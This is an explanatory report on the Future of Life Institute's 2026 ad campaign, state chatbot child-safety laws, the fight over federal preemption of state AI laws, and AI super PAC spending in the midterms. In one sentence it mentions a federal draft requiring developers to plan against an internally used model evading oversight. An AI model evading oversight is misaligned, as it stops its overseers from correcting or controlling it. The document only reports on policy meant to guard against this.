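On 9 February 2026, FLI launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign that could cost up to $8 million. It began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with an initial six- or seven-figure sum for each state, according to *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026). The local news site Cardinal & Pine (2026) reported that North Carolina's share was $1.2 million, for television, streaming and online advertisements.

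One advertisement, "Hands", shows people at work, with the message that tools have never replaced the people who held them. It ends with the words "Protect what's human, regulate AI", as Combs reported in *Protect what's human*. Another is about whether children will still have the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents, and be able to think for themselves. Megan Garcia, who endorsed the campaign, sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following long conversations with a chatbot. Garcia and the companies later settled out of court.

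Legislatures in at least three of the states took up bills that matched this message:

- **Iowa** passed SF 2417, which Governor Kim Reynolds signed that spring. From July 2027 chatbots must make clear that they are AI and encourage suicidal users to seek help. Companies may not offer minors points or similar rewards for using a chatbot more, Iowa Public Radio's *AI safeguards for minors bill awaits governor's signature* (2026) reported.
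- **Maine** passed a law against offering AI therapy without a licensed professional, with exceptions such as approved research, as the law firm Orrick summarizes it. A broader bill to keep children away from humanlike chatbots died when the legislature adjourned in April, according to LegiScan's *ME LD2162*.
- **Kentucky's** House unanimously passed a bill on AI companions and addictive social media, but it died in the Senate. Its sponsor blamed lobbying by Meta, according to the Hoptown Chronicle's *KY bill regulating kids' social media had bipartisan support, AG backing*.

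Meta reported spending only about $5,600 on lobbying for this and other bills in Kentucky that session, while FLI had committed at least $100,000 to advertising there. The bill's failure suggests that public support and a unanimous House vote do not guarantee a law if a company can persuade a few senators.

It is unclear how much FLI's advertisements contributed to the laws that did pass. Twelve states enacted laws on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). At least seven of those were outside the campaign's five states, so Iowa might well have acted without the advertisements.

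Iowa's law also leaves out much of what FLI wants. Ritland (2026), in *Iowa's new AI law is a start, but stronger regulations are needed*, pointed out that companies do not have to verify a user's age, report serious incidents or submit to independent audits under the law, and that only the attorney general can enforce it. Ritland had helped draft Iowa's earlier laws on sexual deepfakes.

### The Florida partnership

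Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, proposed an AI "bill of rights" in December 2025 at an event where Garcia spoke in support, according to WUSF (2025). In March 2026 he directed state agencies to work with FLI on two projects. FLI announced the partnership, which did not require passing a bill, in Hardin's *Governor DeSantis Directs Florida State Agencies to Partner with Future of Life* (2026).

The first is a curriculum to help crisis counselors recognize when a chatbot has contributed to a patient's distress or dependency. The second is an online form where parents, teachers and others can report harm from AI products to the state. Florida plans to use the reports to inform future laws.

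Neither project places a duty on AI companies. The form could still be valuable, because outsiders know little about how often chatbots hurt people. But it will collect claims from people who believe a product harmed them, and those claims won't show how common such cases are or whether the chatbot caused the harm. FLI would need better evidence than a large number of complaints to show that chatbots in general are dangerous.

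### From bioweapons to chatbots

In 2024 Aguirre warned Californians about cyberattacks, autonomous crimes and biological weapons. By 2026 FLI was appealing to voters in other states about their jobs and children. The laws that fit this later message do little about the dangers Aguirre described. Iowa's law, for example, requires chatbots to tell users that they are AI, but a chatbot could comply fully and still help a user design a pathogen.

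FLI still has its older concerns. While promoting the campaign, Aguirre told Cardinal & Pine that AI threatened "the human race as a whole". In November 2026 FLI published a statement condemning Anthropic for racing toward AI that can build itself. FLI changes its emphasis to suit its audience, as advocacy groups ordinarily do, but someone who saw only "Hands" would not guess that its sponsor also wants to ban superintelligence.

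FLI's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures published on 24 July, would require an independent evaluator to certify a chatbot as safe for minors before release. The state would choose the evaluator, and companies would pay into a public fund instead of paying the evaluator directly. The bill covers any chatbot offered to the general public, including companion apps and general assistants like ChatGPT. It is close to the licensing system that Tegmark proposed to the Senate in 2023, but the test is harm to children instead of catastrophe.

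The bill is tougher than California's SB 1047 in several ways. It has no cost threshold, so it would cover the startups that SB 1047 exempted. Companies would be liable for injuries their chatbots caused even if they had taken all reasonable care, and users could sue. At FLI's suggested rates, a company that knowingly broke the rules would owe at least $25,000 for each affected child.

The company would also need a new evaluation after any substantive change to the model or its safety filters. That could stop a company from quietly weakening its safeguards, but it could also delay an urgent fix, because the bill makes no exception for changes that make a chatbot safer.

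The required tests cover mental health, physical harm, data practices, design and financial exploitation. None is specifically for weapons of mass destruction or escape from human control. But a state that adopted the bill would have a roster of independent evaluators and the power to keep a chatbot off the market, and its legislature could later add tests for those dangers.

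## Why does FLI oppose federal limits on state AI laws?

Congress has passed no law requiring companies to test frontier models for safety, so most of the binding rules come from the states. FLI opposes preemption mainly because it would remove those rules before Congress had passed anything as strong. Between May 2025 and March 2026, Republicans in Congress and the White House tried four times to override state AI laws, offering little or no federal regulation in return. Two later drafts in Congress offered much more regulation, which makes it harder to say what FLI would accept.

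### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's tax-and-spending package. One provision would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules in their place.

For example, Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 a few months later, and the House's moratorium would have barred the state from enforcing it until 2035. The attorney general could not have fined a company for refusing to publish a safety plan or failing to report a dangerous incident. The Senate's version was milder on paper because it tied the freeze to federal broadband money, which a state could turn down.

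FLI ran a video advertisement against the moratorium. Jason Van Beek, who knew Senate Republicans from his years with John Thune, told The Washington Post that a nail salon in Washington would have "more rules to follow than the AI companies". FLI's newsletter *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation* (2025) lists 40 state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states and more than 140 organizations among the moratorium's opponents. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, said most Republican governors also opposed it.

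On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision, a long freeze on state AI laws that gave the public nothing in return. FLI often cites that vote, but fewer senators oppose preemption than the count suggests. Thune and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, both voted to strike the provision, and a year later both were negotiating a bill that would override state laws.

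### The defense bill, the executive order and the White House plan

In November 2025, congressional leaders tried to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, but that attempt also failed. Congress passes this defense bill every year, so it is a convenient place to attach measures that might fail on their own. FLI's Jones (2026), in *Head of US Policy on the White House AI legislative recommendations*, accused the leaders of trying to "sneak it into" the bill.

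In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. SB 53 stays in force unless a judge strikes it down, and the order creates no new federal statute that SB 53 could conflict with. Jones called the order an attempt to bypass Congress and "fairly weak" without new legislation. That seems legally right, though the threat of a federal lawsuit could still discourage a state from passing a bill.

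On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress to limit state AI laws. Its proposal would let states keep their power over zoning, general consumer protection and their own use of AI, but would override state laws that limit AI development. These would probably have included SB 53, because it imposes duties on developers.

Kleinman replied that a framework with preemption "without meaningful guardrails" was "just another handout to Big Tech". He also accused David Sacks of trying to block a child safety bill in Utah. FLI said this broke a White House promise not to stand in the way of such laws. The accusation matters to FLI's case because a promise to spare child safety laws does little to protect them if officials fight them one at a time.

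### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still regulate how people use and deploy the models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

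In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. The plans would cover theft of model weights, safety incidents and the danger of a model used internally evading oversight. A company that broke the rules could owe up to $1 million a day. The draft also calls for twice-yearly audits of the largest developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

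The federal draft would affect SB 53 very differently from the moratorium. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. Those standards are tougher than SB 53, which requires no audits and limits fines per violation, not per day. Someone who cared only about catastrophic risk might well prefer the federal draft.

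The states would lose the power to go further. If a new danger appeared in the first year, California could not respond by requiring companies to get outside approval before training a model. It could still regulate chatbots for children, because that concerns deployment. FLI's Safe AI for Kids Act would probably survive for the same reason, although a company might argue that requiring tests of every substantive change to a model amounts to regulating development.

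FLI's allies objected to the trade. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would make federal standards a maximum for state laws rather than a minimum. His group ran ads against it in Trahan's home state, Massachusetts. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Industry and labor groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

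FLI stated its position most clearly in a joint letter that September, asking for a federal minimum that states could exceed. The draft would not have let states do so for three years.

In July Obernolte and Trahan moved the rules for frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The bill is meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards. On 19 November three other House members, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline for a competing bipartisan safety bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

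### The Senate draft

In September 2026 Thune, Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that came closer to what FLI wants. It would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court, as Stan (2026) explained in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The bill would also override state AI laws.

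If a company trained a model that was good at designing pathogens, the commerce secretary could demand proof that the company was taking reasonable precautions, under a power described in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). If the proof was unconvincing, the government could stop the release and defend its decision in court afterward, whereas Anthropic's draft bill would require the court case before the government could stop the release.

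The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. FLI and its allies sent Thune their letter days after the first reports of the talks. The draft met part of their demand for binding federal standards but conflicted with their request for a federal minimum. Their call for mandatory independent audits was directly relevant to the dispute over testing.

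By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that the committee could take up the bill only in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

### The case for one national standard

Supporters of preemption argue that a developer sells the same model everywhere and can't realistically train a different one for each state, so the strictest state's rules on development in effect apply everywhere. Andrew Ng, who at the Senate forums had dismissed fears of catastrophe, made this argument for the White House plan. He warned that a bad law in just one state could stifle AI development across the country and perhaps the world (Ng, 2026, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*). Ng would let governments restrict harmful applications of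 AI but would not let individual states limit its development.

Obernolte focuses more on giving developers "clear rules of the road" and says the FRONTIER Act would protect Americans from catastrophic risk while keeping the country ahead in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's office added that the federal government can implement standards for audits, transparency and whistleblowers better than the states can. This is plausible because the Commerce Department already employs AI safety researchers and federal agencies know far more about weapons than state legislatures do.

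FLI argues that no national standard exists yet, so states have to keep "filling the void", as Kleinman put it when SB 53 became law. Carson similarly said that states have repeatedly acted on technology over the past two decades while Congress stalled.

The cost of complying with state safety laws for frontier models is a weak reason to override them. There are still few such laws. Trahan's office named those of only three states, and a company can follow SB 53 mostly by publishing documents and reporting incidents.

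Ng's worry about future laws is harder to answer, because FLI is counting on the effect he fears. If California required independent testing before release, companies would probably also test the models they sold in Texas. FLI would welcome the wider testing, but Texans would have had no say in California's law.

Supporters and opponents of preemption disagree about which mistake is worse. If states remain free to regulate AI, an unwise state law might slow useful research everywhere until legislators repealed it. A dangerous model might reach the public if Congress preempted state laws and the federal law was weak, because no state could stop it. FLI thinks this second mistake could be impossible to undo. Someone who shares Ng's view of catastrophic risk will see little reason to risk slowing research to guard against it.

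### Would FLI accept any preemption?

Kleinman's phrase "without meaningful guardrails" suggests that FLI would accept preemption if it came with strong enough safeguards. So does his remark about filling the void, which implies that state regulation is a stopgap. But he didn't define "meaningful", and FLI claimed in the same statement that "no one thinks preemption is a good idea except Big Tech". That claim is hard to reconcile with the actions of Trahan and Klobuchar, who both negotiated over preemption to get safety rules.

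The September letter is stricter than Kleinman's phrase, because if states may always exceed the federal minimum, no guardrails are strong enough to justify a federal ceiling on state laws. But it was a joint letter, and FLI's partners care about many consumer harms that a law on frontier models would not address. It was also addressed to people who were negotiating, and it makes sense in a negotiation to ask for more than one expects to get.

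FLI has good reasons to compromise. A state ban on superintelligence would do little if a developer could train its models in another state, so FLI's biggest demands require federal law. The power to block a release would go further than SB 53 and would resemble the testing and bans in FLI's AI Threat Prevention Act. If FLI accepted a three-year freeze on state laws about frontier development in exchange, it could get much of what Max Tegmark asked the Senate for in 2023.

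A freeze that also covered chatbots would be much harder for FLI to accept. Its campaign depends on parents and church groups who want their states to protect children now, and they would have little reason to give up those protections for a federal rule about bioweapons. FLI has not rejected preemption in principle, but the proposals of 2025 and March 2026 were easy for it to refuse. If the talks resumed, the Senate draft would test whether FLI is willing to accept preemption in practice.

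### The 2026 midterms

The fight over preemption moved into the elections. As a charity, FLI could not support or oppose candidates. Most of the money came through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot donate to candidates.

Leading the Future, the largest AI network, launched in August 2025 to support light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

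Carson and former Republican congressman Chris Stewart founded a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who want stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm says it has raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the nonprofit millions on the condition that the money not go toward elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network.

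The networks' biggest contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's frontier safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result did not give the industry an obvious ally.

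After that, both networks became more cautious. By late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, by Sledge's count. The results in seven of those races, using figures from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, were as follows:

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data center group | Annie Andrews (D) |
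| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R), from Leading the Future | Sam Forstag (D), after Flint conceded |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her, from the pro-regulation Guardrails Alliance | Don Davis (D) |
| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D), from Leading the Future; $857,000 for Scott Singer (R), from Public First | Jared Moskowitz (D) |
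| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First | Manny Rutinel (D) |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary, from Public First | Shomari Figures (D) |
| Nebraska, Senate | About $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), from Public First | Pete Ricketts (R) |

Two days after the election, Kleinman (2026) wrote in *The pro-human movement is winning* that voters in "ruby red and navy blue states" had backed candidates who ran on regulating AI and rebuked those who took Silicon Valley's money. His best example is South Carolina, a conservative state where Andrews won a Senate seat by more than four points. She used the industry's spending against her opponent, whom she called "Data Center Darline".

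The other races support his claim less well. Leading the Future was on the winning side in one of its four races and Public First in two of its four, too few to show that voters preferred one network's policies. Party affiliation explains the results better, since Democrats won six of the seven races regardless of which network had spent money there. In Florida, the industry's candidate beat the one Public First supported. Bores, whose record on AI regulation was among the strongest of any candidate, had lost with $15 million in support.

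Widely quoted totals also exaggerate how badly the AI industry did. White found that crypto and AI super PACs together spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races, but more than $64 million of that was crypto money in a single Ohio Senate race. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White warns that safe seats inflate a super PAC's win rate, but because of them, many industry-backed candidates won.

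Kleinman's claim about the public mood has stronger support. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. Anger about data centers also helped Democrats win control of Congress, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). But a person can oppose a data center because of noise or higher electricity bills and have no opinion about independent tests for frontier models.

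The change of control in Congress may matter more for preemption than any of these races. Bills that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and Cruz will then lose his committee chairmanship. House Democrats rejected the Great American AI Act within hours of its release, so the next majority is unlikely to give the industry a freeze on state laws without getting something in return. It could still agree to one in exchange for strong federal rules, as Trahan and Klobuchar were prepared to do, but Trump would have to sign the bill.
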